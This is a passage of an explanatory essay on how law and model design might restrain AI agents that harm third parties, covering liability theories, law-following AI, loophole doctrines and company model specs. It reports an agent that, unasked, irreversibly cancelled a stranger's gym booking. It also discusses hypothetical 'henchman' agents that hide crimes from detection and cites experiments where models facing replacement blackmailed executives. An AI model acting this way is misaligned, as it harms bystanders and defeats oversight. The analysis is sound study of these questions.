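English judges in the nineteenth century excused an employer whose driver had gone off on "a frolic of his own", and modern law has a similar exception when an employee acts purely for private reasons. Everything a loyal agent does is meant to serve its owner, so this excuse would almost never be available. If a human assistant had removed the stranger to improve Bird's chances, that would probably have counted as part of the job. Under Lior's analogy, Bird would then have to pay, even though he hadn't asked for the removal.

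It is not always obvious who an AI agent's employer is. People who hire an independent contractor, such as a courier firm, generally aren't liable for its wrongs. A customer who pays a monthly fee for Instinct can't inspect or retrain it, and has about as much control over its methods as over a courier's route. It would therefore usually make more sense to treat the company as the employer, since the company is richer and can change the agent.

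Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to applying agency law directly to AI agents, arguing that these are software and don't respond to incentives and penalties as an employee does. They also worry that the comparison with employees helps people who want to claim that software has become generally intelligent or even conscious. The first objection is weaker against Lior's proposal, because the owner or maker would pay, and people and companies do respond to penalties.

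A bigger limitation is that employment law makes an employer liable only if the employee did something wrong. A human assistant who gets up at dawn and takes the last restaurant table has wronged nobody, so his employer owes the other diners nothing, and the same would be true of an agent's owner.

### Judge the act as if a person had done it

Many legal claims depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, which is a problem when an agent acts without its owner's knowledge, as the criminal law's treatment of the gym case shows. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School accept that current AI systems have no intentions in the human sense and argue that courts should judge them by objective standards instead. A court could treat an AI as intending the foreseeable results of its actions, or ask whether the people and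 companies using it met a standard such as reasonable care. They also argue that a company shouldn't owe less care because it replaced a human agent with software.

The difference could decide the gym member's case. Courts generally refuse claims for purely financial loss, but they make an exception when someone deliberately interferes with another person's contract. If the member had a contractual right to her place, she might have had such a claim against a person who cancelled it on purpose. Bird did not intend the cancellation, and the law does not recognise his agent as having intentions. A court that followed Ayres and Balkin could still treat the cancellation as intentional, because anyone who cancels a booking can foresee that its holder will lose it, and Bird or a maker would then be liable.

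Some experts also want prosecutors to act against the makers of AI agents. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports such a call in Australia. Criminal courts will probably be more cautious about presuming intent, since a conviction can send someone to prison.

Ayres and Balkin are especially concerned about AI that spreads falsehoods or defames people. Desai and Riedl reply that developers already train models to refuse many requests from bad actors. At best, this reply only partly addresses the gym case, because that case involved no bad actor.

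A court applying an objective standard must also choose what to compare the agent with. No person checks Resy 200 times an hour, so the court might find Instinct's behaviour excessive if it compared the agent with a reasonable diner. If it compared Instinct with other booking agents, the same behaviour could look normal, increasingly so as more owners got agents. Even if the checking was unreasonable, the diner who missed the table would have to show that the owner or maker owed her a duty to protect her from financial loss, and under current law she would probably fail.

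### Charge for disasters in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for companies that develop and deploy dangerous AI. He would add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that the company risked a disaster it could never pay for.

Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million, but the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter the company, because after the disaster it would be bankrupt and the courts might not be operating. Now suppose the same flaw has a 10% chance of first causing a $500,000 accident that reaches court. The court could add $10 million to the award, so the company would expect to pay an extra $1 million, which equals the expected harm from the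 disaster.

Weil's extra payment makes up for harms whose damages would be too large to collect. It would therefore apply even if victims noticed every small accident, unlike damages that are multiplied because many wrongdoers escape detection. He would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance, so they would pay some of the cost earlier, at the time of release.

The calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows. Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI disaster differ by many orders of magnitude. If a jury chose one in ten thousand instead of one in a million, the extra payment would rise from $10 million to $1 billion. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition that Weil would relax. In the example, the punitive award is twenty times the ordinary damages, twice the maximum ratio that American courts tend to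 allow.

Booking a restaurant table creates almost no risk of catastrophe, so Weil's extra damages would hardly ever apply to it. The case for them is slightly stronger with the gym, because a model that finds and uses a flaw in a gym's software may do the same in a hospital's, and a court could treat the removal as a small warning of a larger danger. But the court could add extra damages only if there were a compensable loss, and someone who missed one pilates class could claim very little.

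### Use agency law as a list of problems

Other scholars use agency law to find what can go wrong rather than to decide every lawsuit. Kolt draws on it, and on economists' theories about delegation, to identify problems with what an agent knows, what it may decide and whom it serves. He doubts that the usual solutions for employees, such as bonuses, monitoring and punishment, will be enough, because an AI agent may act too fast to watch and for reasons nobody can interpret. He wants new technical and legal arrangements that make agents' actions visible and make the people who design, deploy and supervise them pay for foreseeable harm.

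Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about monitoring, because software can record more of what it does than a human agent could. They treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and look for engineering solutions. These would rely largely on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another. A website can use its API to control which requests it accepts, regardless of the agent's goals.

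The gym case shows both the promise and the weakness of this idea. The gym's API stopped the agent from acting for another user when it tried to restore the stranger's place, but one missing check had already let the cancellation through. That mistake harmed the stranger, not the agent's owner or the programmer.

A booking platform could also use its API to limit how often an agent looks for a table. A strict limit would help other diners without a lawsuit, but the platform would have to choose to set one.

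Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents in the duty of loyalty, though this would not protect the diner who competes with an agent's owner. In their earlier paper, they proposed that agents should disclose whom they act for, which would make it easier to trace a harm to the owner.

### Which losses remain

The examples of the gym member, the diner and an ordinary taxpayer show the limits of these rules. Suppose an agent finds a lawful scheme that saves its owner $1 million in tax, and 50 million other taxpayers make up the difference, at two cents each. None of them could sue the owner even if the loss were larger, because people owe tax to the state, not to other taxpayers.

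Many countries have general anti-avoidance rules that let tax authorities disregard artificial arrangements, and such a rule might defeat the scheme. If it doesn't, the tax authority has no claim either, and the loss continues until the legislature changes the law. Suing the agent's maker instead of its owner wouldn't help, since neither has committed a legal wrong.

The table assumes that the diner lost her reservation to an agent that had permission to check the site, and that none of the proposals would change which kinds of loss courts recognise.

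| Rule or proposal | Removed gym member | Diner beaten by rapid checking | Taxpayer who bears the cost of a lawful scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract and negligence law | Possible claim, most easily against the gym | No claim | No claim |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Almost certainly no claim, because the waitlist is professional data | No claim for a purely financial loss | No claim |
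| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Easier proof, if national law recognised the loss | No claim | No claim |
| California's AB 316 | Owner and makers lose one defence | No claim for the defence to defeat | No claim for the defence to defeat |
| Employer-style liability (Lior) | Probably a claim against the owner or maker | No claim, because the agent did nothing wrong | No claim |
| Objective standards (Ayres and Balkin) | Probably a claim, if her place was a contractual right | Probably no claim, even if the checking was excessive | No claim |
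| Strict liability with punitive damages (Weil) | At most a small claim, with extra damages if the court saw a warning of disaster | No claim | No claim |
| Agency law as a model (Kolt; Desai and Riedl) | Possible claim if the harm was foreseeable; a better API would have prevented it | No claim, but the site could limit checking | No claim |

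## Would an agent built to follow the law avoid the problem?

Liability makes an owner pay only after her agent has harmed someone and the victim has found out. Developers could instead build agents that refuse to break the law. Such an agent would not delay the secretary-general's plane, even if nobody could discover who did it. But it would still cut in line at the supermarket, because that is usually legal. Whether it would use a loophole depends on how it interprets the law. Courts in some fields, especially tax, already look beyond the law's wording.

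### Loyalty within the bounds of the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, considers future agents that can do anything at a computer that a human expert can. Such agents could be as competent at theft and blackmail as at ordinary tasks like booking flights. The article therefore proposes "law-following AI", meaning agents that serve their owners loyally but refuse to do anything illegal for them. Human agents already work on roughly these terms. Under American agency law, an employee has no duty to carry out an unlawful instruction and is personally liable if he carries one out.

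The alternative to a law-following agent is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI henchman, a loyal agent that will break the law for its owner. A henchman is careful, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could lose him the shipment. It can also be more useful to its owner than a human accomplice. It has no reason to testify against her in exchange for a lighter sentence, and it may hide its crimes even from her so that she can plausibly deny knowing about them.

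O'Keefe and colleagues expect people to want "henchmen", agents that will break the law for their owners. Most owners would be horrified if their agent seriously harmed somebody, but many might not mind if it broke the law in minor ways. Each refusal makes an agent less useful to its owner, so a maker whose agents refuse may lose customers to one whose agents don't.

The proposal would also make the agent itself a "legal actor", with legal duties but not necessarily any rights. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Language models can read a statute and adjust what they do, so they are more like this imaginary knife than a real one, which nobody blames for a stabbing. The people who develop and use agents would also have a duty to make sure that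 their agents follow the law.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds precedents for this. In Spain, for example, an investment fund isn't a legal person, but people can sue it and regulators can fine it. An agent could have a similar status, with its own reserve of money to pay fines. The harder question may be whether duties can work without rights. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that several participants thought a court could judge an agent fairly only if the agent had some rights, such as the right to appeal.

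### A prisoner with nobody to sue

Liability is especially weak when an agent works for a government. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, so the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's sight. Even if the state is immune from such claims, the prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay on the warden's behalf.

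Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note. The statute allows claims only against a "person", and the agent isn't one. The medical staff aren't liable either, because they believed the note, and the state is still immune. The prisoner has suffered the same injury as before but gets nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore keep agents out of such jobs unless tests showed that they reliably follow the law.

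They also worry about coups. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. A government staffed by henchmen would lose that safeguard.

O'Keefe and colleagues are much less certain about requiring private owners to use law-following agents. If every private agent needed official approval, the state could hold back useful technology and restrict people's freedom. The workshop's participants disagreed about whether liability would be enough to restrain private companies. Few doubted, however, that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials. The case for requiring law-following agents is therefore strongest in prisons and armies, and weaker for the shopping and booking agents in Russell's argument.

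### The bad man and the red light

In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man doesn't care what is right and only wants to predict what the courts will do to him. Holmes meant this as a way to study law, not as advice on how to live.

A loyal agent is a "bad man" by design, because the law affects its choices only through what its owner can expect to pay. The philosopher David Luban distinguishes the bad man from the "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay and then obstructs the effort to collect the money. O'Keefe and colleagues note that henchmen are closer to the very bad man, and so is Russell's Robbie, which responds to strict liability by acting in ways that can't be detected.

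The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described a different attitude in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Someone who watches a busy junction for a while can predict that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red, but the drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. Hart called the drivers' attitude the internal point of view. A driver can take it without believing that the rule is morally good, as long as he accepts the rule as a standard for his own and other people's driving. O'Keefe and colleagues claim only that makers can design software to act as if it accepted a rule, not that software can accept one in the way a person does.

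If they succeed, this largely answers Russell's objection to strict liability, because an agent that refuses to break the law even when there is no chance of detection has nothing to gain from hiding.

But someone can accept a rule and still look for ways around it. A driver may stop at every red light but cut through a petrol station to avoid one where that's legal. A law-following agent may treat all laws this way and remain as indifferent to other people as a henchman is.

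The model in SocioHack received no reward for plans that broke a ban, but it still kept finding loopholes. Those bans only listed earlier tricks, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent trained on real law would behave.

### What the agent would refuse

A law-following Robbie would not sabotage the plane, steal from bank accounts, or commit fraud to get Harriet a discount. If the agent in Melbourne had been built to follow the law, it would probably have left the stranger's gym reservation alone, provided it recognised that cancelling it was unauthorised. These harms are serious, and an agent that reliably refused to cause them would be a great improvement on a henchman.

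It is less clear whether a law-following agent would obey minor rules. O'Keefe and colleagues haven't settled which laws it should have to obey, though they consider the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law the most important. An agent could obey those laws and still breach a website's terms of use, as Instinct did when it checked Resy 200 times an hour.

An agent built to follow the law would still cause lawful harm. Robbie would still cut in line and hold five restaurant tables until the last moment. If the duty to rescue applied to robots, he would help a man having a heart attack in Berlin but walk past one in London to save the ice cream. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that many immoral actions are legal, "often rightfully so".

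A law-following agent could also use the law against people. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects agents to become "consumers of law" that make contracts and may even go to court to achieve their goals. Suppose an agent sends a small shop a weak but arguable demand for $200, and a lawyer would charge the shop $500 to answer it. The shop will probably pay the $200. The agent may have broken no law, and it can send the same demand to a thousand shops.

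### Why choose the law over morality?

Makers could train agents to follow moral principles as well as the law, and O'Keefe and colleagues don't object to some moral training. But they think research should focus on the law, mainly because they consider law more legitimate. Elected legislators make laws, whereas a few unelected employees choose a company's moral principles. In 2024, for example, Google tried to make its Gemini image generator show more diverse people. Gemini then produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused Google of imposing its politics on users.

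The law also has more authority than ethics and is more precise. People broadly agree that it is found in constitutions, statutes and court decisions, but there is no comparable list of moral texts. Courts can settle disputes about what a law means, and no institution can do the same for ethics.

Hernandez Delgado replies that laws can lag behind social change, reflect the biases of dominant groups, and conflict between countries. The argument from legitimacy is also weaker where legislators have made no decision. They deliberately let a new café take an old one's customers, but they probably never considered whether a robot may cut in line. A law-following agent would treat both as permitted, although only the first reflects a democratic decision.

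Hernandez Delgado mainly doubts whether makers can get an agent to follow the law reliably. She cites experiments by Lynch and colleagues in 2025, in which 16 leading models worked for simulated companies. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between their goals and the company's, every major model did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive. Direct instructions against such behavior reduced it but didn't eliminate it. An agent might therefore obey the law in tests and break it later.

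She also cites a more encouraging test, in which eight models received 322 requests for help in violating the laws of war and most refused more than 90% of the time. But these requests were blatantly illegal, and a booking agent will rarely face such a clear case. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so neither result is strong evidence about agents on sale now. And a model that ignores a legal prohibition under pressure may also ignore a moral one, so this problem is no reason for makers to choose morality over law.

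### Mrs Gregory's six-day company

Courts have long dealt with people who obey the wording of a law but defeat its purpose. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares in another business. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company, and her old company transferred the shares to it under a rule that exempted corporate reorganisations from tax. Six days after creating the new company, she dissolved it, took the shares and sold them for about $133,000, paying tax at the lower rate for capital gains.

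In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), every step the taxpayer took fitted the wording of the statute. The US Supreme Court accepted that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, but it asked whether what she had done was "the thing which the statute intended". The statute was about reorganising a business, and the new company she had set up had never done any business. The court therefore treated the shares she received through it as a dividend.

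The decision closed a loophole that no written rule prohibited, but it also made the law harder to predict. The first tribunal to hear the case had ruled for Mrs Gregory, so even specialist judges could disagree about how far to look beyond the law's wording.

American courts developed this idea into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction counts for tax only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. If she says her purpose was profit, the profit she could reasonably expect must be substantial compared with the tax she saves.

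Suppose a company owes $100,000 in tax, and its owner's agent finds a set of trades that almost cancel out. Read literally, the tax code would treat them as a loss large enough to eliminate the tax. The company can expect to make $1,000 from the trades after fees.

The plan fails both tests. The trades leave the company in almost the same economic position as before, and a profit of $1,000 is only 1% of the tax saved. The company would still owe the $100,000, plus a penalty of 20%, or 40% if it had not adequately disclosed the facts on its tax return. Relying on a lawyer's advice in good faith would not excuse it from the penalty.

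A henchman might use the plan anyway. If the tax authority has a one in ten chance of discovering an undisclosed scheme, the expected bill is a tenth of $140,000, or $14,000, for a benefit of $101,000. Only a chance of discovery above 72% would deter it. A law-following agent would refuse however unlikely an audit was, because the economic substance rule is part of the law. So even an agent that cares only about legality must consider a rule's purpose when the law requires it.

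The answer would be less clear if the company expected to make $30,000 from the trades. Congress didn't say what share of the tax saving counts as substantial. It also left courts to decide when the doctrine applies, and they generally don't use it against ordinary choices such as financing a business with a loan instead of new shares. Good tax lawyers could easily disagree about the $30,000 plan, and an agent would have to choose which interpretation to follow.

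### Britain's double test of reasonableness

Britain's 2013 general anti-abuse rule is meant to limit this uncertainty. It covers arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes. The tax authority can cancel the advantage if the arrangement is abusive, that is, if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. Signs of abuse include contrived steps and an intention to exploit shortcomings in the tax rules.

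The word "reasonable" appears twice in this test so that a judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still let it stand if other people could reasonably think otherwise. The authority has to prove its case, and it must first ask an independent panel for an opinion. These safeguards protect ordinary tax planning, but they also let through schemes that many people would call loopholes.

Both countries' rules protect the treasury, and other taxpayers only indirectly. Neither would help a restaurant with four empty tables.

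### Rights that people can abuse

Many civil-law countries, such as France and the Netherlands, have a broader doctrine that can protect private people, under which a court can find that someone has abused a right even though he stayed within its terms. In a 1915 French case, a landowner put up tall wooden frames with iron spikes next to a neighbour's airship hangar, and they damaged an airship. The spikes were on his own land, but they had no use except to harm the neighbour, so the court ordered him to remove them and pay damages.

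English law took a different view in *Bradford v Pickles* (1895). A landowner dug into his own land and reduced the water supply to the city of Bradford, apparently so that the city would buy him out. The House of Lords held that he could do this whatever his motive.

A rule that forbids only spiteful acts would do little to restrain a loyal agent. Germany's civil code, for example, forbids using a right when the only possible purpose is to harm someone else. A loyal agent always has another purpose, which is to benefit its owner.

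The Dutch civil code also covers people who use a right for a purpose other than the one it was given for, or whose interest in using it is far too small compared with the harm. The right to cancel a restaurant booking is there for guests whose plans change, but the agent that drops four of its five tables just before dinner planned to cancel from the start. At $80 for each empty table, its owner gains a little more choice at a cost of $320 to other people. A Dutch court might well call this an abuse.

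It might also disagree, because the code gives no figure for how much harm is too much. Judges use the doctrine cautiously because people need to rely on their rights. It is doubtful whether the doctrine covers things that anyone is free to do, such as looking at a website, since these don't involve a specific right that somebody could misuse.

### Telling an agent to follow the purpose

A maker could tell its agents to respect the purpose of every rule, whether or not a court would enforce that purpose. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent that follows only the wording will find the nearest strategy the wording doesn't block, while one that follows the purpose has to use moral or social judgement to work out what the purpose is. Its maker then has to choose values for it, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

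The first half of this argument is convincing, and SocioHack supports it, but the second half is too strong. Working out what a rule was meant to do is a narrower task than deciding what is right. A tax lawyer can explain what a tax break is for even if she thinks Congress should never have passed it. But the evidence doesn't always settle what a law is for. New York's law on restaurant reservations, for example, might be aimed at all resale or only at unauthorised websites. An agent that has to choose between those purposes is making a value judgement.

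O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead predict how a court would rule. It would then follow the law's wording or its purpose, whichever a court would follow. Its predictions would have to ignore any chance of bribing a judge or hiding evidence, since neither makes an act legal. This seems the best available answer for questions that courts decide. But few people would sue over five restaurant bookings, so the agent would have few rulings on such disputes to learn from.

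A loyal agent may also be a biased judge of its own plans. In the experiment with an ambiguous tax law, models leaned towards the reading that suited their client. Even an unbiased agent will make mistakes, and if it picks the most profitable of a hundred plans it considers lawful, it is especially likely to pick one it has wrongly judged lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that someone must be able to tell a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation, but they leave open how to do this.

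An agent that refused every doubtful plan would annoy its owner, because it might turn down legitimate tax relief or an ordinary cheap fare. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues point out that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. If an agent's maker chose whether it should follow a rule's wording or its purpose, that choice would also apply to millions of owners at once. If the maker misread the purpose of restaurants' cancellation rules, all its customers would lose a freedom that the restaurants had meant to give them.

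As a compromise based on the British test, an agent could refuse to use a loophole only when nobody could reasonably think the rule was meant to allow it. The table compares what different agents would probably do if each action benefited their owners.

| Action | AI henchman | Agent that predicts the courts | Agent that also refuses obvious loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage a plane without getting caught | Does it | Refuses | Refuses |
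| Use the tax plan with a $1,000 profit | Does it if an audit is unlikely | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hold five tables and drop four | Does it | Does it in most countries | Refuses |
| Check constantly for tables on a site that allows it | Does it | Does it | Does it |
| Cut in line at the supermarket | Does it | Does it | Does it |

The last two rows are the same for every agent because there is no relevant rule whose purpose the agent could follow. Legislators could write one for supermarket queues, and a law-following agent would then wait its turn. But they would have to write a new rule for each new kind of lawful harm, and Russell complained that they could never keep up.

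## Would it help to make the agent care about other people?

An agent that follows the law will still cut in line, because the law rarely forbids it. Russell's remedy, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is to build machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from how people behave. He means everyone's preferences, so a shopping robot would consider the people in the queue as well as its owner.

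### Putting a number on strangers

Let *w* be the weight an agent gives to other people's losses compared with its owner's gains. If *b* is the owner's benefit and *h* the harm to everyone else, the agent takes an action when

*b* > *w* × *h*

This formula looks like the earlier one for Harriet's caring factor, but the maker builds *w* into the agent, so *w* applies even if Harriet cares about nobody.

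Suppose Robbie brings a full trolley, which will take ten minutes to check out, to the six-person queue from the earlier example. If he goes to the front, Harriet saves 12 minutes and the six people lose 60 between them. With a *w* of 0, their loss counts for nothing and Robbie cuts in. With a *w* of 0.1, it counts as six minutes, which is less than 12, so he still cuts in. With a *w* of 1, it counts as the full 60 and he waits. Robbie waits only if *w* is at least 0.2 (12/60).

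| What Robbie is buying | Harriet saves | Others lose | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carton of milk (20 seconds) | 12 minutes | 2 minutes | Cuts in | Cuts in | Cuts in | Cuts in |
| A basket of food (2 minutes) | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | Cuts in | Cuts in | Cuts in | Waits |
| A full trolley (10 minutes) | 12 minutes | 60 minutes | Cuts in | Cuts in | Waits | Waits |

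A very small weight is enough to prevent the worst behaviour. Suppose Robbie could give a man having a heart attack a 10% better chance of living another 20 years, an expected gain of about a million minutes of life. If melted ice cream is as bad for Harriet as losing ten minutes, Robbie stops to help at any *w* above 0.00001. Preventing ordinary rudeness takes a much larger weight.

Robbie also has to estimate the harm, *h*, and he can't know who in the queue is about to miss a bus. If his estimate is half the true harm, a weight of 0.2 has the same effect as a weight of 0.1. He could plausibly make that kind of error, since some language models favoured their client when they interpreted an ambiguous tax law.

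### Who would buy an impartial robot?

*Russell’s Human Compatible* quotes a passage in which Russell concedes that no one would buy a robot that cared about everyone equally, so no company would make one and humanity wouldn't benefit. With a *w* of 1, Robbie would abandon Harriet's errand whenever he could do more good for a stranger. Somebody nearly always needs help more than Harriet needs her groceries, so he would rarely help her.

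Russell therefore suggests that Robbie should be somewhat more loyal to Harriet, perhaps in a way related to what she paid for him. If society wants Robbie to help other people too, it may have to compensate her for his time. For example, if Robbie costs $10 an hour to rent and spends three hours a week carrying shopping for elderly neighbours, the town could pay Harriet $30 a week.

Russell offers these only as possibilities, and both have problems. If more expensive robots are more loyal to their owners, they will give strangers less weight than cheap ones do, and rich people's robots will push in ahead of poor people's. Compensation makes sense when Robbie helps a neighbour, but not when he waits his turn. Nobody pays drivers for not running people over, and an owner who could claim money each time her robot didn't jump a queue would have an incentive to send it to more queues.

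### A partly loyal robot may still steal

Hanson objects in his review that Robbie could steal or cut lines for Harriet if he puts any more weight on her than on others. Under the formula, Hanson is right about simple transfers. If taking $200 from a stranger's bank account sets her back exactly $200, Robbie does it at any *w* below 1. In practice the stranger would lose more. If she also spends $100 worth of time sorting it out with the bank, *h* is 300 and the threshold falls to two-thirds, but Robbie still steals at a *w* of 0.5.

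Complete impartiality wouldn't solve this either. If Harriet is poor and the account belongs to a millionaire, $200 may do her far more good than it does him. A robot that gave their interests equal weight would take the money, because the formula includes only who benefits and by how much, not whose money it is.

Makers can deal with theft by combining the weight with a rule against breaking the law. Hanson's objection then applies only to lawful harm, where it is weaker. A robot with a *w* of 0.5 will still cut in with a basket of food, but unlike a purely loyal robot, it won't do anything that harms others at least twice as much as it benefits Harriet.

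### Harming people and failing to help them

Robbie might not need to weigh the harm he does and the help he could give equally. One commenter on Hanson's review claims that a negative weight on harming others is the same as a big positive weight on helping them. This is true of the formula above. With a weight of 1, Robbie doesn't push in with a full trolley, but he also leaves to help strangers all day. Another commenter replies that a machine's goals can treat losses and gains differently if both are measured from the status quo.

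For example, Robbie could give a weight of 1 to losses he causes other people and 0.05 to help he could provide them. He would then wait his turn with the trolley, and he would leave Harriet's errand only for a stranger who would gain more than 20 times what she lost. He would still stop for the man having a heart attack. Many decent people behave roughly like this, and Harriet might well buy such a robot.

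However, two weights can make an agent too cautious. In the earlier example, a new café would earn its owner $40,000 a year, save customers $30,000 and cost an older café $50,000. An agent with a single weight of 1 counts a net loss to others of $20,000, which is less than its owner would earn, so it opens the café. An agent with the two weights counts the older café's loss in full but only 5% of the customers' savings, or $1,500. It calculates a harm of $48,500, which is more than its owner would earn, so it turns down a business that would leave people $20,000 a year better off overall.

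To avoid this, the agent has to know which losses people have a reasonable claim to avoid. By custom, a shopper has a claim to her place in the queue, but a café has no claim to its customers. An unbooked restaurant table is a harder case. Taking it doesn't normally wrong the other diners, but they might feel differently if an agent got it by checking a hundred times a second. So besides giving weight to other people's interests, the agent needs to understand social norms well, and sometimes people haven't agreed on a norm yet.

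### What Anthropic tells Claude

Makers of commercial agents already tell their models to consider third parties, though they don't give a number for how much. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which it published in January 2026 and which describes the character and behaviour it wants them to have. In it, Anthropic distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from other people whose interests Claude should consider. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people.

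Anthropic also asks Claude to be careful about helping people do things that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society". Claude should consider how likely and how severe the harm is, whether anyone could reverse it, how many people it would affect and how vulnerable they are. An agent needs roughly this information to estimate *h*.

Other factors work more like changes to *w*. Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody asked it to take, and considers harm that Claude causes directly worse than harm that somebody else commits with its help. It says, for comparison, that a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions.

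It is hard to tell how much weight this gives to third parties overall. When a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Anthropic wants Claude to do whatever is most beneficial, which taken literally suggests a *w* close to 1. But when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing their interests. Suppose Claude is buying a car for a user who would pay up to $10,000 from a seller who would accept $8,000. Each dollar off the price saves the user a dollar and costs the seller a dollar, so an agent with a *w* of 1 wouldn't care which price they agreed on. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude can bargain hard as long as it doesn't deceive the seller.

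Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules and accepts that this makes Claude less predictable. That preference seems sensible, because a single weight on other people's interests works badly across both queues and car sales. But someone who might lose out to a Claude agent can't tell in advance how much weight it will give her loss.

### What OpenAI tells GPT

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, the public rules for its models, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the rules now follow five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Two of the others, minimising harm and care, concern third parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to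 the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms.

The rule about social norms could keep Robbie in his place in line at the supermarket, even though no law does. It gives less guidance on how often to check a booking site.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes some of OpenAI's examples. In one, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, and the airline says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another, the model knows that a user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking. It writes an invitation to Leo's birthday, with ramen and mini-golf, and doesn't mention his sobriety. The model protects Leo's privacy even though he is a third party who never gave it an instruction.

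### Do the models comply?

Both companies admit that their models don't fully follow these documents. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help its models absorb the principles. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals.

The pilates case may be an example. It happened about three months after Anthropic published the constitution, and Bird's agent ran on Claude. If his account is accurate, the agent removed the stranger directly, without being told to, and in a way it couldn't reverse. Under Anthropic's guidance, all three weigh against an action. But one unconfirmed incident can't show how often Claude does such things.

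Existing tests only partly answer this question. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) came with the company's own early results on how well its models followed the rules, but both the rules and the models have changed since. The 2026 supplier experiment tested obedience to a rule rather than concern for other people. Mentioning a small fine made one model much less obedient, so a model's consideration for others may also depend on how the owner describes the task.

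### An instruction from the owner

Owners can also tell their agents how to behave. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* describes Graham Barlow's safeguard, which limits his agents to the options open to an ordinary user. It costs him nothing, and he doesn't have to choose how much weight his agents give other people's interests or wait for the agents' maker to act.

An agent is likely to take an instruction to care about other people seriously. Clubic reports that OpenAI wants its models to stay within the limits a user has set, even when crossing them would benefit the user. But the 2025 blackmail experiments showed that agents don't always obey instructions.

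The wording also leaves gaps, because an ordinary shopper can cut in line and an ordinary diner can book five tables and drop four. An owner could instead tell the agent to do only what she could politely do herself, and no more often than she could. That would rule out 200 checks an hour, but she would also lose much of the speed she is paying for.

The main weakness of this remedy is that it depends on the owner. Bird would probably have gladly added Barlow's instruction if he had thought of it, but an indifferent owner like Harriet has no reason to. A maker could include the instruction in every agent by default, but would then have to decide whether owners could remove it.

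### Who sets the weight, and who can change it?

For now, makers decide how much their agents care about strangers. An article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic's constitution borrows the authority of public law for a corporate product, and that Anthropic keeps the final say. The people in the queue aren't Anthropic's customers and have no vote in its decisions, yet a small change in *w* could affect many of them. If a maker raised *w* from 0.1 to 0.2, all its agents would stop taking actions that do between five and ten times as much harm to others as they benefit the owner.

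A legislature could more legitimately choose a minimum weight, but it would struggle to enforce one. An inspector would have to infer an agent's weight from many of its choices, and would need to know how much harm each choice did, because a language model doesn't contain a number labelled *w* that the inspector could read.

The report by O'Keefe and colleagues on the law-following AI workshop mentions another possibility, that agents could owe legal duties to a wide range of people, perhaps including the general public, and balance those duties against one another. Strangers would then have some legal standing, but the agent would still have to decide how much weight to give each of them.

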